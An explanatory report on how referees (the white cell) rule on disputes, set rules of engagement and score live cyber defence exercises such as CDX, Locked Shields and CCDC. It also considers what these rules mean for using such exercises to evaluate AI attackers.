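# White cell adjudication, rules of engagement and scoring in live cyber exercises

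## Live cyber exercises and their teams

A live cyber exercise is a contest on a closed computer network. A red team breaks into working systems, and a blue team tries to keep the attackers out while keeping the systems in service. Armed forces and universities run these exercises mainly to train defenders. They are called live-fire exercises when the attacks are real and the defenders respond in real time. Referees, known as the white cell, enforce the rules, settle disputes and control the score.

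In a typical incident during such an exercise, a blue team finds an intruder reading messages on its mail server, cannot work out how the intruder got in, and switches the server off. This cuts off the intruder, but it also leaves everyone on the defended network without email. The white cell has to decide how much to penalize the defenders for the shutdown, and whether the attackers keep credit for the messages they had already read.

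Organisers have answered this differently. Under the *CDX 2017 Exercise Directive*, the rulebook for a student exercise run by the US National Security Agency, email was a required service that earned points only while it worked. The head of the white cell could restore points case by case when a team had been containing an attack. The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), written for a US college competition, is stricter on paper. It treats any disconnection of a service as unauthorised, with a possible penalty that depends on how severe the disconnection is and how much the business needs the service. If a simulated employee then fails to log in, the team loses points. It can recover them by explaining the cause in an incident report, provided that the red team confirms the activity and the response was appropriate. The attackers lose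 only a foothold when a service is shut down, because neither rulebook gives them a score of their own.

The white cell's penalty for shutting down a server matters more when the attacker is an AI agent and the exercise is used to judge how dangerous it would be to a real company. If the penalty is small, defenders will shut the server down early and the AI will look weak, but if it is severe, they will leave the server running and the same AI will look strong. People already use cyber competitions in roughly this way. Anthropic has entered its model Claude in them as a form of model evaluation, and *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes turning an AI attack system on student teams at a regional final.

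### Who does what

Organisers name teams by colour, and the colours beyond red, blue and white vary between exercises. The table lists the team names used in three exercises. The names for Locked Shields, NATO's large annual exercise, come from three of its organisers in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022). The names for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) come from NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) for the 2026 season.

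| Role | CDX, 2017 | Locked Shields, 2022 | CCDC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Red cell | Red team | Red team |
| Defenders | Blue cells | Blue teams | Blue teams |
| Referees | White cell | White team | White team |
| Infrastructure staff | Headquarters infrastructure team | Green team | Black team |
| Simulated users | Gray cell | User simulation team, inside the white team | Orange team |

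The white cell has duties besides refereeing. In CDX it played the defenders' military headquarters, sending them orders during play and giving each blue team a liaison who could make urgent decisions on the spot. In Locked Shields it runs the legal and media parts of the scenario. In the Northeast round of CCDC, white team members write and grade the injects, which are business tasks that arrive during the attack, such as a request from a manager or a repair ticket.

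Infrastructure staff build the network and keep it running. Their work affects the score because a service can fail for reasons unrelated to either side. Locked Shields organisers can award a bonus to a blue team that lost points through a fault in the core infrastructure, which the team does not control.

Without simulated users, a blue team could protect its network by shutting off services that people need. CDX used software that searched the web, opened email and clicked links as an office worker would, alongside people who logged in remotely. Locked Shields has human testers who work through a list of things a user should be able to do and open a ticket when one of them fails. Simulated users also help the attackers. In CDX they sometimes played the naive employee who brings malicious code onto a machine. In Locked Shields the red team can ask them to run a file on a workstation, because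 the scenario assumes that someone has tricked them into it. The exercise therefore tests what happens after a user has been deceived, but not whether the attacker could have deceived one.

### From build phase to debrief

CDX shows the sequence most fully because its students built their own networks. According to the 2017 timetable, planners first met on 24 October 2016, more than five months before play. By mid-December the organisers had virtual machines ready for the schools, and in January each school chose between those and its own hardware. The scoring software was available for connection tests in February. A mock exercise, the final rules, and ready-made workstation images for every team followed in March.

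Play opened at 10:00 on 10 April 2017. All required services had to be running by 14:00, when the red team could start scanning, and the attacks began at 09:00 the next day. Blue teams worked until 22:00 each day and then had to leave the building with everything switched on, but the red team could continue overnight. The organisers held a short review, or "hotwash", at 16:00 each day. Scoring stopped on the afternoon of 13 April, the winner was due to be announced at noon the next day, and in-person debriefs followed a week after the exercise. The head of the red team also had to give the schools a detailed account of each compromise within ten days.

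CCDC has no build phase for the competitors; students take over an existing "commercial" network and have to run it. The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), which hosts the national event, presents this as what sets the competition apart. At the 2026 Northeast regional, teams played for about six hours on Friday and five on Saturday. The red, black and white teams gave debriefs on Sunday morning, before the awards.

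Blue teams in Locked Shields also receive a finished network, and every team's has the same layout. In 2022 they had one day to learn it before two days of attacks. The preparation now seems longer. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) lists 13 to 21 April as the training and familiarisation phase for Romania's team in 2026, followed by play on 22 and 23 April, though the team may have spent some of that phase on other training.

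These differences affect how to interpret a successful attack. A red team that broke into a CDX network had defeated a design that the students chose and had months to prepare, while a CCDC red team faces defenders who have only just taken over someone else's machines.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Every scoring scheme in these exercises is based on three security properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the mail server, confidentiality means that only people entitled to read a message can read it. Integrity means that only people entitled to change a message can change it, so nobody else can replace the bank account number on an invoice. Availability means that staff can send and receive mail when they need to.

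CDX scored each property using evidence a referee could check. A blue team lost confidentiality points when the red team proved it could read protected information, and integrity points when the red team proved it could alter tokens, the planted files that stood in for that information. The blue team lost more points if the red team proved it had full administrative control. Blue teams earned availability points for as long as a service stayed up.

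A defender who switches off the mail server protects confidentiality and integrity but gives up availability. If a scoring scheme counted only confidentiality and integrity, a team that unplugged everything would get full marks. If it counted only availability, a team would lose nothing when an attacker copied every message without disrupting the service. Organisers therefore have to decide how much weight to give each. In 2022 Locked Shields gave uptime and attacks the same total weight so that teams would not gain by going offline.

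A server can pass an automatic availability check and still be useless to the people who depend on it. The CDX rules named some policies that the white cell would treat as unrealistic, such as blocking every email attachment or making users choose a new password every hour. Either policy might stop an intruder, but no office could work under it for long.

### Three exercises

The NSA's **Cyber Defense Exercise (CDX)** began in 2001 for cadets and midshipmen at military academies. The 2017 edition had sites at four US academies and the Royal Military College of Canada, and NSA experts led the attacks over three days. Undergraduate teams competed for a trophy, while graduate teams took part outside the contest. Students could use only open-source or free software, so that no school could gain an advantage by spending more on software. The organisers wrote that they cared much more about a valid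 educational experience than about the contest, and conceded that schools with different resources rarely compete on equal terms.

The most detailed public rules for CDX date from 2016 and 2017, before NSA replaced it with the NSA Cyber Exercise in 2018. NSA described a later edition of the new exercise as three days of work on subjects such as forensics and policy, ending in a combat exercise where teams both attacked and defended. CDX is still useful here because few organisers have published their scoring systems in as much detail.

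**Locked Shields.** The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run Locked Shields every year since 2010. Blue teams act as rapid reaction teams sent to help Berylia, a fictional island country under attack. The 2026 edition brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 nations in 16 teams, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Over two days, the teams faced about 8,000 attacks on systems including power grids, 5G networks and, for the first time, an election system. Most participants played from their home countries.

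A blue team in these exercises is more like a small organisation than a squad of technicians. Spain's team had 186 members, including lawyers, intelligence analysts and press officers, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *Spain achieves its strategic objectives in the 'Locked Shields 2026' exercise* (2026). The overall rank combines several abilities, so the team could come twelfth overall despite coming first for usability, which measures whether legitimate users could keep working during the attacks.

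The detailed papers on Locked Shields scoring date from 2019 and 2022. In *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025), CCDCOE announced that it had introduced a redesigned scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience. Usability was evidently still a category in 2026, but the weights and formulas in the earlier papers may no longer apply.

**CCDC** is a competition for teams of up to eight full-time US college students. More than 200 institutions took part in the 2025 season and ten reached the final, according to UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025). The competition's stated purpose is to let colleges assess how well their students understand and manage the protection of a company's network. Teams gain points by keeping services up and completing injects, and lose points when the red team gets into their systems.

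The 2026 final again had ten student teams, according to Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026). They competed virtually for 16 hours over two days, 24 and 25 April. One team lost its main identity systems, which control who can log in, and had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept arriving, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). The red team had roughly 30 members, according to one of them, qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, and Anthropic fielded an eleventh blue team made up entirely of AI agents.

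### Nobody scores the attacker

All three exercises exist to train and rank defenders, and the red team's role is to provide the attacks they defend against. In Locked Shields, the blue teams are the main training audience, and everyone else, including the attackers, counts as an organiser and does not compete. CDX's organisers described the real contest as the one between each school and the red team, but only the schools were scored.

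A CDX red team that tried a technique on one school had to make a good-faith effort to try it on all of them, so that each faced a similar challenge. When it captured a token, it had to record how it got in and suggest what would have detected or prevented the access. A real intruder would instead concentrate on the weakest target and keep the best technique secret for as long as it worked. Locked Shields holds workshops before play to bring its attackers to a similar skill level, but its organisers admit that some remain more skilled than others and that treating every blue team equally is impossible.

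Training also shapes how realistic the game needs to be. In *R-EACTR*, Dobson, Podnar and colleagues (2017) compared a military cyber exercise to a sports team's practice match with referees. They had used their design method in about 30 live-fire exercises. They noted that realism costs money, so the designer looks for the point where the exercise is cheap enough and still realistic enough to have the desired training effect. That level of realism is sensible for training, but it may be well short of what someone would need to predict how an attacker would fare against a real company.

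Scores are also used in training. *Cyber Taxi* (Knüpfer, Bierwirth and colleagues, 2021) lists motivation, feedback, tracking progress and comparing trainees among their uses. These uses can conflict. An organiser who wants people to learn may adjust the tasks during play to suit a struggling team, but a fair ranking requires the tasks to stay fixed. Participants care about the ranking. When the organisers of Locked Shields withheld the general table in 2021 to emphasise individual feedback, most blue teams posted their totals in the common chat, so anyone could reconstruct the table.

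The same centre also runs an offensive exercise, Crossed Swords. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition included AI agents. However, the exercises with the best-documented scoring are defensive ones, which keep the attack as constant as they can and compare the defenders. To measure an AI attacker, an organiser would have to keep the defenders and their network constant and vary the attacker.

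## How the white cell reaches a ruling

In CDX, a student whose blue team had lost points for switching off its mail server could complain to the referee in the room and ask for them back, but the white cell required a written record before it would treat the complaint as official. *White Cell Rules of Engagement* (Sclafani, Norwood and Titcomb, 2016) sets out the procedure for the 2016 exercise, and every referee had to sign a statement that they had read and understood it.

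### One dispute, from ticket to appeal

The complaint became a ticket, an entry in a shared tracking system. Referees, attackers, defenders and exercise leaders could open one. They labelled it a question, an incident or a problem, but the label did not change how the white cell handled it. The ticket went first to the referee stationed with the blue team. That referee could hand it to a colleague at headquarters, but still had to make sure the team got a satisfactory answer. Under the rules, referees had to treat a ticket as their top priority, but they had no deadline.

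The referee then gathered the facts. For the mail server, these would include when the service stopped, whether the red team was on the machine at that moment, and whether the students were trying to contain the intrusion or had given up on the server. The rules did not specify what evidence a referee needed or how sure the referee had to be.

The referee could not close this ticket alone because it could change the score, and any scoring adjustment needed approval from both the head of the white cell and the exercise's technical lead. The referee then wrote the outcome in a "Decisions" field, cited the rules or earlier tickets behind it in a "Reference" field, and told whoever had opened the ticket. The citations gave CDX a basic form of precedent, since a referee at one academy could check how a colleague at another had handled the same kind of shutdown.

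A blue team that disliked a local referee's answer could ask to escalate the ticket to headquarters. The 2016 rules name nobody above headquarters, but the 2017 NSA directive let teams appeal its decision to the technical lead, whose ruling was final. Under the directive, a team emailed its dispute to the headquarters white cell and copied its local referee. The white cell sent vague complaints back for clarification and could consult anyone relevant before deciding. Complaints that needed research had to arrive by 15:30 to be on the agenda for the 16:00 review.

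According to the two documents, the technical lead helped approve every scoring change in 2016 and heard final appeals in 2017. If the 2016 approval step still applied in 2017, teams were appealing to someone who had already agreed to the ruling.

The documents also differ on who could see a dispute. In 2016 the white cell copied a team into a ticket only if the ticket contained nothing the team should not see. In 2017 every dispute, its correspondence and the final decision went into a log that all the blue teams could read. This let a team check whether a rival had received a more favourable ruling for the same conduct. The drawback is that teams could also learn what to look for by reading another team's complaint about how an intruder got in.

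Iowa State University's student competitions, which run on a simulated internet called ISEAGE, have a shorter procedure. Under the ISEAGE *Competition Rules*, a team member, mentor or coach takes an objection to the head of the area concerned. This is the leader of the simulated users for usability checks and the leader of the white cell for most other matters. The competition director, who also picks the members of the white cell, hears any appeal and makes the final decision. Neither Iowa State nor CDX provides for a review by anyone outside the organising staff.

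### Two referees for each team

In the 2016 CDX, each blue team had at least one referee on site and a counterpart at headquarters in Maryland. The local referee answered questions and watched the students. The headquarters referee sorted incoming issues and passed the important ones to the head of the white cell. The referees communicated over a chat server that recorded their messages, so referees at other sites could follow decisions as they happened.

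A local referee could make urgent decisions, for example when a blue team wanted to clean up an infected workstation. The team had to consult the white cell first, because the work might interrupt a simulated user. But under the 2017 directive, only the headquarters white cell could apply the scoring rules or award bonuses and penalties. The red team and the people running the simulated users could report an apparent failure but not score it.

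A local referee knows a great deal that would help the students, including how the red team broke into other networks and how other schools stopped it. *White Cell Rules of Engagement* barred referees from sharing information about red team operations, the weaknesses that attackers had used against a competitor, or another team's tactics and infrastructure. If the exercise leaders decided to release extra information, every blue team had to get it. A referee could help work out whether a technical fault lay with headquarters or with the school, but if it was the school's, the students had to fix it alone.

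These barriers are hard to maintain when players are angry about a decision. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) describes an attempt to run a similar system in a US Army battle simulation, rather than a cyber exercise, with 496 participants. Its white cell also took written requests to overturn results. As players got used to the process, they skipped the intermediate steps and walked into the white cell's work area to argue their case. There they could see information about the enemy that was meant to stay hidden from them. Many of the written requests were incomplete or made no sense to the reader.

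Yanoschik also gives an example of why a referee should hear both sides. In an earlier experiment, a player asked the white cell to bring back 15 dead soldiers because an enemy had "appeared out of nowhere" and started shooting. The enemy's players explained that their soldier had spent about four hours creeping into position undetected. A blue team that reports an impossible intrusion may likewise have missed the earlier steps. However, a CDX referee who learned from the red team how it got in could not tell the students until the exercise ended, and so might have had to reject a complaint without giving the real reason.

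### Automatic scores, evidence and judgement

Software determined much of a CDX score without a referee. It checked the services and matched captured tokens against its own records, and NSA automated scoring decisions where it could. This made the treatment uniform, but the scoring did not account for why a team had acted. If the checking program on a workstation restarted, the team lost 15 minutes of that machine's availability points, whether a student had rebooted the machine by mistake or to remove malicious code.

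NSA told the white cell to try to rely on data from the scoring system and on what its own people at the schools had seen when it had to step in. Two referees might still disagree about whether the red team had proved a compromise, but they would be disagreeing about a question of fact.

The 2017 directive also allows rulings that it calls subjective. Faculty could give their students "minimal assistance", for instance, and the white cell judged how much was too much. It also ruled on unrealistic security policies. A blue team that launched its own attack could lose up to half of its total points for each violation, and the white cell decided how many.

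The white cell could add points to a team's total or subtract them. NSA did not set aside a block of points for these adjustments, and the directive states no maximum in either direction. Each entry for compliance needed a value to two decimal places and a description that every participant could read. This made the adjustments easy to audit but did not ensure consistency, because the white cell had no schedule of point values for deciding whether containing an intrusion on a mail server was worth 0.50 points or 5.00.

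Iowa State uses both fixed and variable penalties. A team that damages a supplied system beyond repair loses 75 points for each fresh copy, whatever the cause. The penalty for getting outside help during the attack is up to 500 points.

### Bonuses and grades in Locked Shields

In Locked Shields, part of the white cell carries out special investigations and can give bonuses or penalties outside the normal scoring categories. It looks, for example, for dummy services that pass the automatic checks but are useless to a real user, and for teams that quietly restrict what the simulated users can reach. The organisers reserve the right to assign special points whenever a team finds a loophole that defeats the purpose of the training. In *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, the organisers list these adjustments among the items with minimal effect on the result.

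Human judgement has a much larger effect through ordinary grading. In 2022, evaluators marked situation reports, legal analyses and media work by hand, and non-technical tasks usually made up 25 to 35 per cent of the total score. Evaluators graded several aspects of each task, giving each aspect a grade from 0 to 12. The organisers chose 12 because different groups of evaluators wanted scales with two, three or four steps. An evaluator using three steps can award 0, 6 or 12, and one using four can award 0, 4, 8 or 12.

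The scoring system then converts each grade into points according to the importance of the task. Before the organisers separated grades from weights, a raw score could be misleading. A score of 1,600 out of 3,200 looked far better than 350 out of 360, even though the first team had earned only half the available points and the second had earned nearly all of them. Analysts can now use the unweighted grades to see how well a team wrote its reports.

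Evaluators using the common scale can still grade the same work differently. An evaluator who uses three steps gives a middling press release 6, but one who uses four has to choose between 4 and 8. This has little effect on the ranking if the same evaluators mark every blue team on a given task. It matters more in comparisons between a team's legal and media work, or between one year's grades and the next.

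### What the players complained about

In 2022 the Locked Shields organisers asked participants for feedback, and 238 blue team members replied, a response rate of about 10 per cent. The replies were mostly positive, and 93 per cent of all respondents said they would recommend the exercise to colleagues. In answer to an open question about what had fallen short of expectations, 13 per cent of respondents commented on the scoring system or points, although the survey had no direct question about scoring.

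The organisers report that more than 40 per cent of respondents mentioned clarity and transparency, and more than 25 per cent wanted more feedback or better reasons for their scores. Only 13 per cent commented on scoring at all, so these figures must be shares of that group, which would mean about a dozen people complained about transparency and perhaps eight about feedback. One respondent wrote that Locked Shields was meant to be "a training exercise, not a game to be scored". The replies show what sort of thing annoyed people, but there are too few to tell how many of the 2,000 or so participants felt the same way.

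Such complaints are common enough to deter some organisers from scoring at all. Writing from the NATO centre that runs Locked Shields, Seker (2019) called scoring one of the most troubling issues in these exercises in *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)*. Seker considered objections from blue teams very likely because the scores usually depend on the white cell's initiative. Cyber Europe, the European Union's large civilian exercise, did not use scores. Seker nevertheless thought competition motivated participants and led to better results.

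### How much of the scoring to hide

Locked Shields organisers think there is a case for keeping some of the scoring logic from the players. Teams can exploit a detailed public rulebook, and it limits how the white cell can respond when something unforeseen happens. Real defenders do not know every parameter of their situation either. CDX also held back information during play. Its scoring system recorded compromises as they came in but reported the resulting scores only every six hours, because students could have inferred from a sudden drop that someone had broken in.

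The argument for disclosing the rules is that people who do not know why they lost points cannot learn much from losing them and have no way to challenge a mistake. Hidden rules also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the white cell treated two teams alike. The organisers of Locked Shields accept that strict and transparent rules allow a more objective evaluation. Yanoschik went further, arguing that players lose confidence in a simulation when the people running it override results without procedures that everyone understands in advance.

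Most of the reasons for secrecy no longer apply once play stops. A team cannot exploit a check that has already run, and a score released after the exercise cannot reveal an intrusion still under way. Organisers who reuse the same checks every year have some reason to keep them private, but they can still publish the rulings and the reasons for them. Publication after the exercise is enough for anyone trying to measure an attacker.

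### Cyber Flag: assessment without a ranking

US Cyber Command's annual exercise, Cyber Flag, uses referees differently because its main aim is to certify teams. C4ISRNET, a US defence news outlet, had exclusive access to the 2017 exercise, in which 12 teams worked towards full operational capability. Each team had at least five assessors. One, the team controller, sat in the white cell and set the pace of the test. Three or more stayed with the team and entered what they saw into a database. A training analyst worked with the attackers to produce a visual record, which the assessors could play back to see whether the team had responded correctly.

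The assessors compared each team with set criteria, so they were free to change the test to suit the team. If a team missed an attacker copying data out of its network, the exercise staff could run the attack again, perhaps in an easier form or with extra intelligence for the defenders. They also tried to find out where the failure lay, since a team's technical staff might be excellent while its intelligence lead had not been paying attention. If a team had not shown a skill that the assessors needed to see, they could introduce an event that required it.

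Changing the test would spoil a ranking, but it makes sense for certification, where the assessors need to know whether a team can do the job after training. However, the results would be a poor measure of the attackers. If the attackers copied the data on the first run and the defenders stopped them on the second, the difference reflects the white cell's help as much as either side's skill.

### Would another referee agree?

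No one appears to have published how often two referees in a live cyber exercise reach the same ruling on the same incident. The usual staffing makes this hard to measure. At the 2017 Mid-Atlantic regional of CCDC, for example, the white cell placed one observer with each of eight student teams. Buchler and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, had each observer rate a team's leadership, communication and other teamwork by scoring 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They briefed the observers each day and told them not to compare teams.

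These ratings were for research and did not count towards the competition score, but they illustrate the problem. Because each team had only one observer, a high rating could reflect either a well-organised team or a generous observer. Calculating how far observers agreed would have required two of them to rate at least some of the same teams.

The closest evidence comes from AI judges in a wargame. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) took 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the aftermath of an AI break-in. In these games, a player states the odds of an action succeeding, a judge turns the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the result. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed only how the target was set. It came straight from a rulebook, from an AI judge that could adjust the rulebook's number, from an AI judge that chose the number freely, or from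 a panel of four AI judges.

Epstein then ran the AI judges a second time on the same actions and die rolls. Judges that started from the rulebook's number changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes, while judges that used their own discretion changed 14 to 16 per cent. Replacing one AI model with another raised the share of changed outcomes by about 3 percentage points, but nine games were too few to confirm that difference.

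The panel's results show the risk of relying on totals. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8. About 24 reversals must have gone one way and 16 the other, so most of them cancelled out. A red team's total number of compromises could hide similar disagreements. Two white cells might each accept 30 compromises but disagree about which 30, and that would matter a lot if only one list included the company's payroll.

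Human referees in a cyber exercise could be more or less consistent than these AI judges. They can inspect a server log, whereas Epstein's judges had to estimate how likely an action was to work. Epstein also measured how much the rulings varied, not which were right. Even so, the result supports CDX's practice of starting from data and written rules, and it suggests that two white cells would differ most on openly subjective rulings.

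### One intrusion, two scores

Suppose that in two exercises, an AI attacker gets into the mail server and reads messages for ten minutes before the students shut the server down. The white cell in the first exercise decides that the students were containing an attack and gives back the points they lost while email was off. The white cell in the second decides that they panicked and adds a penalty for cutting off the simulated users. The CDX rules allow either ruling. Anyone judging the AI by the points its victims lost would conclude that it did more damage in the second exercise, although it did the same thing in both.

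The ruling also affects how the other blue teams play. In CDX they could read about it in the log, so one lenient decision on the first day could encourage all of them to unplug their servers on the second. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argued that wargame designers are wrong to treat referees as impartial controllers, because referees are "dominant players". His argument applied to games that explore unfamiliar problems, not ones that teach officers about well-understood ones. It would therefore apply to a test of a new AI attacker, but not to CDX, which was built to teach.

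Speed adds to the difficulty. Having a referee investigate each ticket and two leads approve each change suits human attackers, who produce a manageable number of disputes. When there are as many findings as at the 2026 western regional, referees have less time to make each ruling and to check how colleagues ruled on similar cases.

An organiser can show how discretion affected the score by publishing it before and after adjustments, with a log of every intervention. Yanoschik explained why the log matters for later analysis. If an enemy destroys ten tanks, the white cell restores four of them, and the enemy destroys those four again, the simulation may record 14 kills from a force of ten. The same problem arises when a white cell rebuilds a compromised server to keep an exercise going and the AI breaks in again. The log would also let the organiser measure agreement between referees directly.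 A second group could rule on the same tickets without seeing the original decisions, and the organiser could report how often the two groups differed and how many points depended on those differences.

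## Limits on attackers and defenders

A referee can penalise a team for breaking a rule only if the organisers wrote it down before play. Some of these rules of engagement protect people and equipment, and others keep the contest fair. Many exist because players in any simulation discover tricks that work only there.

The US Department of Energy's *Rules of Engagement for Exercise Players* covers a different kind of exercise, in which guards defend a site against mock attackers and both sides fire lasers instead of bullets. A player can hide from a laser behind a thin hedge that would not stop a bullet. The Department calls this "false cover". A controller tells the player to move, and rules the player dead if they stay put.

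Some defenses work only because a cyber exercise is artificial. If the red team attacks from only a handful of addresses, a blue team can protect its mail server by blocking them, but a real intruder would probably find new ones. The red team can also exploit the exercise setup, for example by breaking into the scoring software.

### What CDX attackers could not do

NSA's rules for the red team at the 2017 CDX were about a page long, and every member had to sign a statement that they had read and understood them. The rules defined an active attack as any direct contact with a blue team's machine, even a port scan, which only checks what services the machine offers. A passive attack meant listening without contact, for example by recording network traffic. Denial of service meant anything that slowed or stopped a blue team's systems, even by accident, such as crashing the mail server while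 trying to read its messages.

NSA's first rule, impartiality, required attackers to make a good-faith effort to try each technique on every school. This kept the ranking fair, but an attacker who found an easy way into one school had to try it on the others, including any that had obviously fixed the problem.

With five sites to attack, an hour of careful work on one network could turn into five hours, so the rule favoured techniques that were easy to repeat over ones tailored to a single school's mistakes. Because the students had designed their own networks, some techniques will have had no equivalent elsewhere. This is presumably why NSA asked for a good-faith effort rather than identical attacks.

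The red team also had to leave the scoring systems alone, including their accounts and network connections. RubberNeck checked whether services were up, and Token Agent handled the tokens. Attackers could alter the tokens, but anyone who altered Token Agent's other files was out of the exercise immediately and had to leave headquarters. None of the other rules on the page had a stated penalty.

If attackers could forge the results, nobody would know how well the students had done. Protecting Token Agent from attack made the exercise less realistic, though, because it was the kind of software an intruder would go after. It had to run on every required server and user workstation. Companies install similar programs to monitor or update all their machines, and an intruder who takes over one of these programs may get access to all the machines at once.

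NSA protected the simulated users' relay machine for similar reasons. The relay could connect to every user workstation on a blue team's network, and headquarters staff also used it to give technical support. A real attacker would value such a machine, but a CDX attacker caught using it had to leave the exercise.

Four blocks of network addresses were also off limits. NSA barred everyone else from using them without the white cell's approval. Otherwise, a blue team could have put its servers there and been immune from attack.

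CDX attackers were never allowed to flood a network with traffic or exhaust a machine's resources. NSA gave no reason, but the sites reached each other through private connections over the public internet, so a flood aimed at one school might have slowed down the others. It would also have taught the students little, because stopping a large flood usually takes help from an internet provider. Real attackers like floods because they are cheap and do not require a break-in. During the day, CDX attackers could still take a service down by getting into the machine and switching it off.

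From 20:00 until 09:00 the next morning, NSA banned every other form of denial of service. NSA still scored availability at night, though on a reduced scale. Without the ban, an attacker could have switched off the mail server just after the students left at 22:00 and kept it off for almost eleven hours. The ban began two hours before the students left, probably to give them time to repair whatever had broken.

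Real attackers often wait instead for a night or weekend, when fewer people are around to respond. The CDX red team could still break in and copy files overnight, but accidental outages also counted, so it had good reason to avoid any technique that might crash something.

The white cell could order the red team to stop active attacks on a particular machine or network, or to stand down completely, in which case the attackers could not even record traffic. NSA did not list the reasons for a pause, but a referee might need one to repair shared equipment or to investigate a dispute before the evidence changed. ISEAGE has a similar rule for Iowa State's competitions, and its red team leader can set further limits to keep the event running smoothly. A real intruder would not stop while the victim's staff fixed a broken router, and may benefit from the distraction.

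During a pause in the Department of Energy's guard exercises, players may not discuss tactics or look around the site more than necessary. CDX's stand-down rule applied only to the attackers, so a blue team could presumably use the stand-down to hunt for them.

NSA relaxed its limits in one case. If a blue team added a machine that lacked Token Agent or could not store tokens, the attackers could destroy it with the white cell's agreement. This discouraged students from moving important work onto machines that did not count towards the score, and probably from setting up decoys. Companies sometimes use fake servers to waste an intruder's time and learn what the intruder wants, but NSA permitted deception only on "non-hosts", which seems to exclude fake servers.

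Other limits protect people. Iowa State sometimes lets its red team into the competition area while the students are away, but the attackers may not search anyone's belongings, take anything without permission or use a personal computer without its owner's consent. They also may not impersonate the referees or anyone unconnected with the competition, which rules out much of a long-used intruder tactic, posing as someone in authority. No attack may leave the simulated internet.

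### Timing and deception in Locked Shields

Attackers in Locked Shields also hold back, mostly by choosing when to do damage. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, they usually attack confidentiality and integrity first and leave availability until the very end. If a service fails before then, the organisers think an overprotective blue team is usually the cause.

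The organisers do not explain this order, but it helps with training, because a blue team that lost its power-grid controls in the first hour would have little left to defend for the next two days. The order is also partly realistic, since ransomware gangs often copy a company's files before they lock them. But Locked Shields simulates an attack by a hostile country, which might want to cut the power at once.

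The exercise also gives its attackers a lot of help with deception, because simulated users run files or upload pictures when the attackers ask. The organisers therefore do not have to write convincing messages or find people to fall for them, and every blue team can practise against an intruder who has reached a workstation.

The assumption leaves out a stage at which real attacks can fail. Phishing, for example, uses deceptive messages to get people to open a file or give up a password, but the recipient may ignore or report the message, or a filter may delete it. In fiscal year 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, assessed military networks during exercises and found that red teams got in mainly through vulnerable web services and phishing. Defenders stopped several attempts by spotting the phishing or configuring their outer defences well. DOT&E did not say how many attempts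 succeeded, so its report does not show how much difference leaving out this stage makes.

The Department of Energy's *Overview, Rules, & Scoring* (2025) goes further. It covers CyberForce, a US student competition about protecting energy infrastructure. Each blue team has six machines. Two of them, an industrial controller and the computer that operators use to run it, are "assume breach" machines that the red team can already enter when the attack phase begins. Students may not block addresses or ports on these machines, and they can lose points for changes that disrupt the red team's work. They earn points by investigating and reporting what the attackers do there. This is a sensible way to teach detection, but students can neither keep attackers out of these machines nor force them out.

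Iowa State's simulated users may not deliberately give passwords to the red team or attack a blue team, and the red team may not approach them in person. An attacker there could not ask for an insider's help, which the red team in Locked Shields would get on request.

### Keeping the network usable

NSA listed realistic and unrealistic security policies for CDX. A team could scan email attachments and remove those that antivirus software flagged, block websites it had positively identified as malicious, and stop programs that showed signs of compromise. It could not block every attachment, have an administrator approve each email before the user saw it, or make users reconfigure their web connections every hour.

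Most of the realistic policies respond to something suspicious, while the unrealistic ones burden every user all the time. Application whitelisting, which lets only approved programs run, is an exception. It burdens everyone, but NSA counted it as realistic and put it first in an appendix of recommended protections.

Whitelisting must have been hard to combine with the other requirements. Simulated users had to be able to run programs that headquarters sent them, open attachments and click on links. Their web browsers had to allow scripts and Java, and their office software had to allow macros, which are small programs inside documents. Attackers have long used all of these to get onto office computers, so a careful administrator would turn off whatever the staff didn't need. Requiring them let the simulated users work like ordinary staff, as NSA wanted, but also kept several routes open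 for the red team.

Having to consult the white cell before handling an incident on a user workstation also slowed down the students on the blue teams. A company's security staff, by contrast, can often disconnect an infected laptop within minutes, before speaking to its owner. NSA did not specify where incident handling began. It listed killing a suspicious program as a realistic policy, but doing so on a user's workstation might also have required permission.

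Iowa State restricts password changes in a similar way. Blue teams receive a list of users and passwords and may not change any required user's password without approval. If they have evidence that an intruder has taken over an account, they can ask for a new password, unless several teams share it. The restriction is understandable because the simulated users need working passwords. Still, it prevents students from changing every password, which might be one of the first things a company does after a serious break-in.

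For the 2026 season, NCCDC bans tools that deliberately break a system's expected functions, such as one that stops every Linux user from getting a working command line or one that cuts all outgoing connections after 30 seconds. Teams also may not move a scored service to another system unless an inject or a local rule permits it. CyberForce also requires services to stay on their assigned machines, and students may not add or rename machines.

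Organisers disagree about whether defenders should be able to block an attacker's address. Iowa State forbids manual blocks, which ISEAGE calls "unrealistic and completely ineffective in the real world of IT", but allows software that blocks an address for a few minutes after several failed logins. CyberForce also bans blocks on specific addresses, though students can otherwise use firewalls on their ordinary machines. CDX let students block traffic from anywhere, but copies of the scoring software ran in many parts of the network, and a team that blocked one lost the chance to earn points from it. CCDC lets teams cut off suspicious connections but holds them responsible if this interferes with scoring.

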